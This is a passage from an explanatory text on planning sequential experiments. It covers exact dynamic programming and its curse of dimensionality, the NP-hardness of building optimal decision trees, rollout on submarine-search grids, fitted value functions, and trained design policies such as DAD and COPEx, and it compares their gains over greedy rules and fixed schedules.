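An exact table needs a finite number of entries. If a sensor can go anywhere along a line, there are infinitely many choices to compare, and if it returns a voltage, infinitely many outcomes can follow each choice. According to Huan and Marzouk, earlier researchers used backward induction with stored tables, mostly to decide when to stop a clinical trial, and this approach is practical only for discrete variables with few possible outcomes.

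The usual substitute is a grid. Suppose an experimenter is looking for a source on a line and the posterior is normal. The state then consists of the sensor's position and the mean and variance of the posterior. With 50 grid values for each, there are 50³ = 125,000 states. If the source is on a plane instead, the sensor's position takes two numbers, the mean two, and the variances and covariance three. With 50 values for each of these seven numbers, there are about 781 billion states.

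Bellman used the term *curse of dimensionality* for the exponential growth in the number of states as quantities are added to the state. Huan and Marzouk use it for the growth in the number of possible histories, or series of measurements and outcomes, as stages are added. A more compact state helps with the first problem, and merging histories helps with the second.

Even a discrete unknown can produce a continuous state. When the balance sometimes gives a wrong reading, the state for nine balls is a list of nine probabilities. Rounding each to the nearest tenth gives 43,758 lists, and rounding to the nearest hundredth gives about 352 billion. Rounding also makes the values approximate, since the true posterior usually falls between grid points. For one known prior and a short horizon, a planner can avoid rounding by following the tree of histories, because each weighing still has only three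 readings. This isn't possible with a voltmeter, because its continuous readings would give the tree infinitely many branches after a single measurement.

Some continuous problems, such as the noisy version of twenty questions, have exact solutions, but these come from formulas rather than tables.

### Choosing from a list of tests

All the savings so far depend on some regularity in the problem. In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest gave strong evidence that no method can plan quickly without such regularity.

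In *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (2005), Adler and Heeringa consider n items and a given list of tests, each of which every item either passes or fails. The task is to build a decision tree that identifies any item with the fewest tests on average, when all items are equally likely. The tests are accurate and always available, with no movement restrictions. In *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (1976), Hyafil and Rivest proved that this problem is as hard as any in the class NP.

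That class, *NP*, contains the yes/no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Here the question is whether some tree needs at most a given number of tests on average, and a proposed tree can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *NP-hard* problems are at least as difficult, and finding the best tree is one of them. Tens of thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that either all of them have fast solutions or none do. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

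Hyafil and Rivest's proof starts with a known NP-complete puzzle, which is to choose triples from a given collection so that every item appears in exactly one of them. They turn each triple into a test of whether the unknown item is one of those three, and add a test for each single item. No test can separate more than three items from the rest, so the ideal tree rules out three new items each time the answer is no. This is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that always found the best tree quickly could therefore also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

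The problem is hard because the experimenter must choose from a restricted list of tests. If the experimenter could ask any yes/no question, a procedure that David Huffman published in 1952 would quickly find the best tree by repeatedly joining the two least likely answers into one.

The problem remains hard even if we accept a slightly worse tree. Adler and Heeringa prove that, for some fixed percentage, no polynomial-time method can always get within that percentage of the best average unless P = NP.

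Planning without feedback isn't necessarily easier. Loxley and Cheung cite a proof that choosing the best fixed set of sensor locations for a Gaussian process is also NP-complete.

### One sensor and two

Some problems that look equally complicated have fast exact solutions. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, consider a wireless temperature sensor that must save energy by taking only a few readings a day. In their model the temperatures form a *chain*, so once the noon temperature is known, the morning's temperatures give no further information about the afternoon's.

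Suppose the sensor can take five readings in 24 hours, each falling into one of ten temperature ranges. There are about 4.25 billion ways to choose five hours and fill in their readings. But if the aim is to estimate each hour's temperature from the readings so far, the state consists of only the time and value of the latest reading and the number of readings left, which gives about 1,200 states.

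Let W_k(a,x) be the least total uncertainty that the planner can expect over the hours after a, when the latest reading was x at hour a and k readings remain. The recurrence is

W_k(a,x) = min over j of { Σ H(T_i | T_a = x) + E[ W_{k−1}(j, T_j) ] }.

Here T_i is the temperature at hour i, and j is the hour of the next reading. The sum covers the hours between a and j, when the sensor is off. With no readings left, W_0(a,x) is the sum of the entropies for all the remaining hours. (At the start of the day there is no latest reading, so the planner uses the prior.)

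For n hours, d possible readings and a budget of B, Krause and Guestrin's algorithm for this case evaluates the score roughly d³Bn³/6 times, or 11.5 million times in the example. This count grows polynomially with the number of hours rather than exponentially.

The method requires the temperatures to form a chain and the score to be *local*, meaning that it is a sum of separate scores for each hour. Many useful objectives are local, including the sum of the hourly entropies, the average squared error and the reward from a separate decision each hour.

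With a second sensor, the problem can lose this simplicity because the latest reading may no longer make earlier ones irrelevant. If the temperatures in two rooms affect each other, an early reading in one room may still provide information about the other room, even after a later reading in the first. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing even a fixed schedule for two dependent chains is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which theorists believe to be much harder than NP. Their proof covers scores based on the value of decisions.

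They also study a *naive Bayes* model, in which several test results are conditionally independent given one underlying cause, such as a disease. Exact planning is still hard in this model, even though this kind of independence supports some of the guarantees for the greedy rule. Calculating the decision value of a given set of tests is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem, and no fast method can approximate it to within any fixed factor unless P = NP. Finding the best adaptive plan is at least as hard as another counting problem, and it is harder still in more general networks.

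The problem is hard because there are so many possible results. Thirty yes/no tests can produce over a billion combinations of results, and each may call for a different decision. But if all thirty tests have the same error rates, only the number of positive results matters, and that number has just 31 possible values. So although the hardness result holds for naive Bayes problems as a class, many particular ones are easy.

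### What NP-hardness implies for a given problem

The same caution applies to Hyafil and Rivest's result. NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in polynomial time. It doesn't rule out a fast method for a family of cases with useful structure, such as threshold questions, or make a single case of moderate size impossible to solve. With 30 items there are about 1.07 billion possible sets of candidates. Trying 40 tests on each gives 43 billion combinations, which is within reach of an ordinary computer, and many of those sets will never arise. With 100 items there are about 10^30 sets, so the computation is feasible only if the tests produce a small fraction of them.

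NP-hardness also doesn't determine how fast the work has to grow. To estimate that, researchers often used a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain kind. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. Estimates of planning time that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, but the NP-completeness of decision trees never depended on it.

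The new algorithms don't make planning fast, either. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method doesn't improve on existing algorithms for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the advantage disappears.

The refutation is also an extreme example of how little one can learn about a particular case from a growth rate. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Counting a problem's states and choices is therefore more useful for deciding whether to plan exactly than knowing its complexity class.

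## Approximate planning, and how much it gains

A planner who can't complete an exact table of values can still use the Bellman recurrence by replacing J_{k+1}, the value of the position that each measurement leads to, with an estimate. There are several ways to make this estimate, but none is sure to do much better than the greedy rule or a fixed schedule, so researchers compare them in simulated experiments. A fair comparison gives every method the same limits, costs and way of calculating information, so that only the planning differs.

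### Rollout

*Rollout* judges each possible measurement by simulating what would follow if a simple rule, called the *base rule*, made all the later choices. In Loxley and Cheung's version, the planner repeats four steps at every stage:

1. List the measurements that are feasible now.
2. For each one, simulate its outcome, then simulate the rest of the experiment with the base rule choosing the measurements.
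3. Add up the information from the whole simulated sequence. If the outcomes are random, run many simulations and take the average.
4. Take the measurement with the highest total, and observe its real outcome.

Suppose there are N measurements to take and C choices at each stage. At the first stage the planner simulates C sequences of N measurements, at the next stage C sequences of N − 1, and so on. With one simulation per choice, the total is

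C × (N + (N − 1) + … + 1) = CN(N + 1)/2.

Loxley and Cheung give the amount of work as O(N²C), so for long sequences it grows in proportion to the number of choices, C, and the square of the number of measurements, N. Planning five measurements with ten choices for each takes 150 simulated measurements, whereas the full tree of histories has 24.3 million paths when each measurement has three outcomes.

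Random outcomes increase the computation needed, because the planner must simulate each choice many times. If the totals typically vary by 1 bit from one simulation to the next, the planner needs about 800 simulations of each choice to detect a difference of 0.1 bits between two choices. *Monte Carlo tree search* reduces this number by simulating choices less often once they look poor.

Rollout can't do worse on average than the base rule if the simulations are accurate and the base rule always makes the same choice in the same state. The base rule's choice is one of the candidates at every stage, so the highest total is at least as large as the base rule's. Loxley and Cheung add that in practice rollout often does dramatically better.

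Looking one choice beyond the greedy rule can be enough to avoid a serious mistake. With the instrument that may be wired backwards, for example, a greedy experimenter never calibrates it and has to check the items one at a time. Rollout with the greedy rule as its base would simulate calibrating first and choosing greedily afterwards. The simulated experimenter would read the digits and identify the item in eleven tests, so calibration would get the highest total. But rollout would fail if two preparatory tests were needed to make any digit readable, because the simulated greedy experimenter would never take the second one.

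### Larger submarine grids

Loxley and Cheung tested rollout on larger versions of the submarine search. Their base rule always moves the ship to wherever its next search will cover the most new squares. From a well-chosen starting square, this rule is optimal on every grid up to 6 by 6. (On the 3 by 3 grid, the greedy mistake was to start in the centre.)

The base rule fails on the 7 by 7 grid. The ship can move so far from the unsearched squares that no single move brings any of them within range. Every move then has an immediate gain of zero, and the program picks whichever it processes first, so the ship may go back and forth forever. Rollout avoids this by simulating each route to the end, which gives a low score to moves that strand the ship.

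The table shows how many searches rollout needs to be certain of locating the submarine. As before, the crew can leave one square unsearched and infer by elimination whether the submarine is there.

| Grid | Squares to search | Searches with rollout | Fewest any plan could need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 48 | 23 | 23 |
| 8 by 8 | 63 | 31 | 31 |
| 9 by 9 | 80 | 39 | 39 |
| 10 by 10 | 99 | 49 | 49 |
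| 11 by 11 | 120 | 60 | 59 |
| 12 by 12 | 143 | 71 | 71 |
| 13 by 13 | 168 | 84 | 83 |
| 14 by 14 | 195 | 98 | 97 |

The lower limits in the last column follow from colouring the grid like a chessboard. The ship stays on squares of its starting colour, and the sonar covers the ship's square and neighbouring squares of the other colour. The crew can therefore search a square of the ship's colour only by stopping on it, and they must stop on all of these squares except one. On a grid with an odd number of squares, the ship does best to start on the less common colour. Rollout meets the lower limit on five of the eight grids and needs one more search on the other three, so its plans are optimal or nearly optimal.

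Loxley and Cheung report in their abstract that planning cut the number of measurements by approximately half. They compared it with checking every square one at a time, not with the greedy rule. The halving comes from the sonar and the ship's movement, which make any plan stop on about half the squares. The greedy base rule also needs about half as many searches as squares on the grids where it works, with 7 searches for 15 squares on the 4 by 4 grid and 17 for 35 on the 6 by 6 grid.

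On larger grids, rollout also ensures that the ship will finish. On the 8 by 8 grid, the number of new squares per search falls at first, then rises at the sixth and fifteenth searches, because the ship has accepted some poor searches to reach better ones. The greedy rule's failure to finish is less informative, because a better way of breaking ties, such as heading for the nearest unsearched square, would stop the ship from going back and forth and might let it finish in nearly as few searches as rollout.

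Rollout also fails on grids larger than those in the table. Loxley and Cheung suggest looking further ahead or using the rollout policy as the base for another round of improvement. Dividing the grid into smaller ones generally doesn't help, because searches near the borders overlap.

### Fitting a formula to the value function

Rollout does its computing during the experiment. Huan and Marzouk do most of it beforehand by fitting a formula to the value function:

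J_k(x) ≈ r₁φ₁(x) + r₂φ₂(x) + … + r_mφ_m(x).

Each φ is a *feature*, a simple quantity that the planner can calculate from the state, and each r is a weight. For a single unknown number, they use six features: a constant, the mean of the posterior, the logarithm of its variance, the squares of these two quantities, and their product. The planner finds the weights in four steps:

1. Simulate many experiments with randomly chosen measurements, and record the states they pass through.
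2. Start with the latest stage that needs a formula. For each recorded state, find the best measurement and its expected total reward, then fit the weights to these totals by least squares.
3. Do the same for each earlier stage, using the formula just fitted for the stage after it.
4. Simulate new experiments in which the fitted formulas choose the measurements. Combine the states they reach with some from random experiments, and fit the weights again.

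The last step improves the formula's accuracy in the states that a good policy visits. During the real experiment, the experimenter chooses the measurement with the highest sum of immediate reward and fitted future value. The computation grows in proportion to the number of stages instead of exponentially. But an error in one stage's formula affects every earlier stage, and such errors can grow exponentially.

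Huan and Marzouk first checked the method on a Gaussian problem with a known answer. An experimenter takes two readings of an unknown number with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 9. Each reading is the number multiplied by a setting d between 0.1 and 3, plus an error with variance 1. The reward is the information gained, minus a penalty of 2(ln v − ln 2)², where v is the final variance. They added the penalty to make the problem harder, because without it the largest setting is always best. They measure information with natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.443 bits.

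The final variance satisfies 1/v = 1/9 + d₀² + d₁², and the expected information gain is ½ ln(9/v). Calculus gives the best final variance as 2e^(−1/8), or 1.765, with a reward of 0.783. Any two allowed settings whose squares add to 0.455 achieve this variance.

Over 1,000 simulated experiments, the fitted policy averaged 0.78, with a standard error of 0.02. Storing the posterior on a grid of points instead of as a mean and variance lowered the average to 0.75. Random settings averaged −8.5. The method can therefore find the optimum, but a fixed schedule would do just as well here, as in the earlier Gaussian examples.

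### Finding a source in the wind

The next test was the contaminant problem, where planning earned 0.15 and the greedy rule, which ignores the coming wind, earned 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02. The greedy experimenter first moves the sensor left, towards the plume, and then has to chase the plume when the wind blows it right. The planner usually moves the sensor right at once, so that it is well placed when the plume arrives.

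Planning roughly doubles the reward after costs, but its advantage is only about 30% before subtracting the base cost of 0.1 per measurement, which no policy can avoid. Adding back the 0.2 for two measurements gives 0.35 for planning and 0.27 for the greedy rule. Part of that advantage comes from lower movement costs. A fixed schedule could also have allowed for the wind, which the experimenter knows about from the start, but Huan and Marzouk compared planning only with the greedy rule here.

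They tested fixed schedules in a version of the problem where feedback helps. The vehicle can use a precise sensor only when the variance of the estimate has fallen below 3. The variance starts at 4, so a good first measurement can make the sensor available for the second. The planned policy accepts a larger movement penalty to take its first measurement near the likely source, and qualifies for the precise sensor in about 55% of trials. The fixed schedule heads right immediately and qualifies in 8%. The planned policy scored 0.26 and the fixed schedule 0.15, again with standard errors of 0.02. The comparison gave the fixed schedule an advantage by letting it use the precise sensor whenever it happened to qualify.

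In a third version, with four measurements, Huan and Marzouk deliberately began the fitting with random measurements from a poor region. The first fitted policy scored −1.20. One round of refitting raised this to 0.65, and later rounds brought it to about 0.70. With a better starting region, the first policy already scored 0.67. Refitting therefore matters mainly when the starting region is poor.

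### Policies trained on simulated experiments

With a fitted value function, the experimenter still has to solve an optimisation problem before every measurement. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, avoid this by training a neural network to choose the next measurement directly from the record so far. A second network, the *critic*, estimates Q_k(x,u), the total reward to expect from taking measurement u in state x and following the policy afterwards. Training works as follows:

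1. Draw a possible truth from the prior.
2. Simulate an experiment in which the policy network chooses the measurements, with small random changes so that the training covers some alternatives.
3. Calculate the final posterior, and score the experiment by the information gained minus any costs.
4. After a batch of these experiments, adjust the critic to predict the rewards better, then adjust the policy to raise the rewards that the critic predicts.

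If w stands for the policy network's weights and μ_k(x) for the measurement it chooses, the effect of the weights on the expected total reward U is

∇U(w) = Σ E[ ∇_w μ_k(x_k) × ∇_u Q_k(x_k,u) ], evaluated at u = μ_k(x_k).

The first factor is how much the chosen measurement would change if the weights changed, and the second is how much the total reward would change if the measurement changed. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The network takes the record itself as input, so the planner needs only one posterior per simulated experiment, at the end.

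On the same Gaussian problem, this method and the fitted value function both averaged 0.775, with a standard error of 0.006. The learned policy took 24 seconds to train, compared with 837 seconds for the value function. Running 10,000 two-measurement experiments then took 4 seconds with the learned policy and almost seven hours with the fitted value function.

Shen and Huan then tested their method on a contaminant source in two dimensions, training each policy on 300 batches of 1,000 simulated experiments. The table gives average rewards after any costs, with standard errors from 10,000 trials:

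| Test | Measurements | Planned | Greedy | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source starts after the first measurement | 2 | 0.615 ± 0.007 | 0.552 ± 0.005 | Not compared |
| Wind grows stronger | 2 | 1.344 ± 0.008 | 1.178 ± 0.010 | 1.264 ± 0.007 |
| Wind, movement costs and more unknowns | 4 | 3.435 ± 0.016 | 3.057 ± 0.015 | 2.856 ± 0.012 |

Planning beat the greedy rule by 11% to 14%. When the source starts late, the first measurement can't provide any information, so under the greedy rule the vehicle stays where it is to avoid the penalty for moving. The planned policy sends it towards a corner, where the second measurement will be most informative.

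The simpler rules rank in opposite orders in the two tests with wind. With two measurements, the greedy rule sends the vehicle to the lower left, where the first measurement is most informative, although the upper right is better by the second measurement. The fixed schedule sends the vehicle to the upper right and beats the greedy rule, even though the schedule can't respond to results. With four measurements and more unknowns, the greedy rule does better because responding to results is worth more than planning ahead.

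The baselines in these tests are reasonably fair. Shen and Huan built them with the same method, giving the fixed schedule's network only the stage number and training the greedy rule's critic only on the immediate reward. Training errors could still have hurt the greedy rule, because a network approximates the best next measurement instead of searching for it directly. The scenarios also favour planning. When the source is off during the first measurement, the greedy rule has no basis for choosing that measurement. Planning may gain less on ordinary problems.

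The planned policy doesn't outperform the greedy rule in every trial. In one trial with the source on the left of the area, the greedy rule scored 1.687 and the planned policy 1.076.

### Training without posteriors

Calculating even one posterior per simulated experiment can be slow. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* describes a way around this that Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 with Deep Adaptive Design, or DAD, the information-based method that ACTION-BED competed against. For each simulated experiment, the planner takes the truth θ₀ that generated the record h, and draws L alternatives from the prior. The score is

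log [ p(h|θ₀) / average of p(h|θ₀), p(h|θ₁), …, p(h|θ_L) ].

A high score means that the truth explains the record much better than the alternatives do, as it should after informative measurements. The average score never exceeds the expected information gain and approaches it as L increases.

The best plan for nine balls and two weighings has a true gain of 3.170 bits. With one alternative, the average score is 0.889 bits, because the score can't exceed 1 bit and one time in nine the alternative is the same ball. With 100 alternatives, the average is about 3.11 bits. A planner who uses too few alternatives will therefore have trouble telling a good policy from an excellent one.

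*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* applies this idea to finding which of many factors affect a product, such as the ingredients and process settings of a drug. Each run sets every factor to high or low. The learned policy matched or beat the strongest fixed Bayesian design, and its advantage was largest when there were few runs relative to the number of factors. Training can collapse into a policy that chooses nearly the same settings every time, but a penalty on extreme network outputs reduces this risk.

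That comparison measures the benefit over a fixed design, not over the greedy rule. Shen and Chen (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions*, train a policy to place several sensors at a time when the unknown is a whole field of contamination rather than a few numbers. Their policy learned to track the contaminant upstream and did better than random placement. Random placement is a weak baseline, so this result is little evidence of the value of planning ahead.

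### Looking a few steps ahead during the experiment

A learned policy can perform poorly if the experimenter faces limits that were absent during training. COPEx, the method Guo and colleagues developed for this situation, combines networks trained in advance with planning during the experiment:

1. Before the experiment, train one network to approximate the posterior from any record of measurements, and another to suggest measurements when there are no limits.
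2. At each stage, build a tree that starts with a possible next measurement. Simulate one or more outcomes, add a follow-up measurement for each, and continue for H further steps.
3. Adjust all the measurements in the tree together to increase the total expected gain, while respecting the limits.
4. Take the first measurement, observe the real outcome, and build a new tree.

Setting H to zero turns COPEx into a greedy rule with the same networks and optimiser, so this rule is the right baseline for judging what lookahead adds. With two simulated outcomes per step, a tree with three steps of lookahead contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 measurements to adjust, and a tree with five contains 63. In a test of locating a signal source with limited movement, the gain generally increased up to two or three steps of lookahead, and further steps added little.

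Guo and colleagues tested a budget with a problem from economics. A simulated participant compares pairs of baskets, each containing three kinds of goods, and rates how much better one is than the other. The experimenter wants to learn the participant's preferences. Large changes from one question to the next could confuse a real participant, so each question costs as much as the total change in quantities since the previous one. The experiment ends when the budget runs out. The table gives the average information gain with 95% intervals from 100 runs:

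| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, no lookahead | 5.26 ± 0.39 | 6.12 ± 0.45 | 10.05 ± 1.39 |
| COPEx, one step | 7.03 ± 0.55 | 7.47 ± 0.55 | 19.47 ± 1.90 |
| COPEx, three steps | 6.36 ± 0.59 | 6.94 ± 0.54 | 28.81 ± 2.03 |
| ALINE | 4.46 ± 0.21 | 5.70 ± 0.24 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
| RL-BOED | 4.93 ± 0.26 | 4.98 ± 0.27 | 0.002 ± 0.00 |
| VPCE | 2.18 ± 0.02 | 2.54 ± 0.25 | 105.75 ± 3.03 |

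With a budget of 100, looking one step ahead increased the gain by 34%, and the intervals are well apart. The result was also higher than the version without lookahead achieved with a budget of 150. One step of lookahead roughly doubled the run time, to about 19 seconds, which hardly matters if the measurements themselves are slow or expensive. (The two networks also took about 15 hours to train.)

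Looking three steps ahead gained less than looking one step ahead. Guo and colleagues suggest that deeper trees use the approximate posterior repeatedly, so its errors build up. They found some support for this in simulated sequences from the source-location test, where a measure of the distance between the approximate posterior and a more accurate one rose steadily from 0.42 at the start to 0.64 after five steps. But they didn't measure this in the preference test. The intervals for one and three steps also overlap at both budgets, so the difference in gain could be due to chance.

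The three other methods in the table are less useful for judging lookahead. ALINE and RL-BOED are learned policies whose training did not include the budget. VPCE chooses greedily but estimates information differently, so its low score may reflect poor estimates as much as a lack of planning.

Even the version of COPEx without lookahead may be a slightly weak baseline, because it looks for the most informative question that fits the remaining budget and otherwise ignores how much of the budget each question uses. Suppose the budget is 3 units. One question uses all 3 units and gains 2 bits, while three independent questions use 1 unit each and gain 1 bit each. A greedy experimenter asks the first question and stops with 2 bits, while a planner asks the other three and gains 3 bits. But an experimenter who ranked the questions by bits per unit of budget would also choose those three, without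 planning ahead.

Guo and colleagues did take cost into account in another set of tests, in which the experimenter learns a mathematical function by measuring it at chosen points. Some points cost more than others, and each must be close to the last. Both the greedy and the planned versions of COPEx weighed information against cost. The planned version still generally gave lower errors for the same total cost, most clearly when the high-cost points formed a single region in the middle. The benefit of planning therefore doesn't depend entirely on comparing it with a greedy rule that ignores cost.

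### Where planning adds little

Planning gained most in these tests when an early choice affected which later measurements were within the experimenter's reach or budget, and when the most informative first choice left the experimenter worse placed for later measurements. Without such a conflict, the greedy rule does nearly as well as planning.

Guo and colleagues repeated the function-learning tests with a limit on total cost and found that the budget affected how much lookahead helped. When the budget allowed about ten measurements, looking three steps ahead gave the lowest errors, followed by one step and then no lookahead. When they doubled the budget to allow about twenty, the version without lookahead did as well as the others. The costs and the limit on movement were the same in both cases, so the movement limit alone was not enough to give lookahead an advantage.

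Their explanation is that a large budget restricts only the last few measurements, so a planner looking one to three steps ahead rarely encounters this limit. The example with four questions shows a simpler reason why a large budget can help the greedy rule. A budget of 6 units instead of 3 covers all four questions, so every order gains 5 bits. In the preference test, though, one step of lookahead still increased the gain by 22% with the larger budget, so the point at which planning stops helping varies between problems.

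Planning also seems to add little for robots that sample an environment along a path. Loxley and Cheung cite Low and colleagues (2009) and Cao and colleagues (2013), who planned such paths with forms of dynamic programming and modelled the environment as a Gaussian process. Greedy algorithms achieved comparable results on their examples, so Loxley and Cheung doubt that dynamic programming was necessary there. They expect their own rollout method to perform much like Cao and colleagues' planner on this kind of problem.

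These robots also have limited movement, but if the quantity they measure varies smoothly over space, they may find useful measurements in most directions. A robot that chooses greedily is then unlikely to strand itself as the ship did on the 7 by 7 grid. Planning also takes more computation with a Gaussian process. With i earlier readings, the standard calculation of the uncertainty at a new location takes on the order of i³ steps, and rollout has to repeat it throughout every simulated path.
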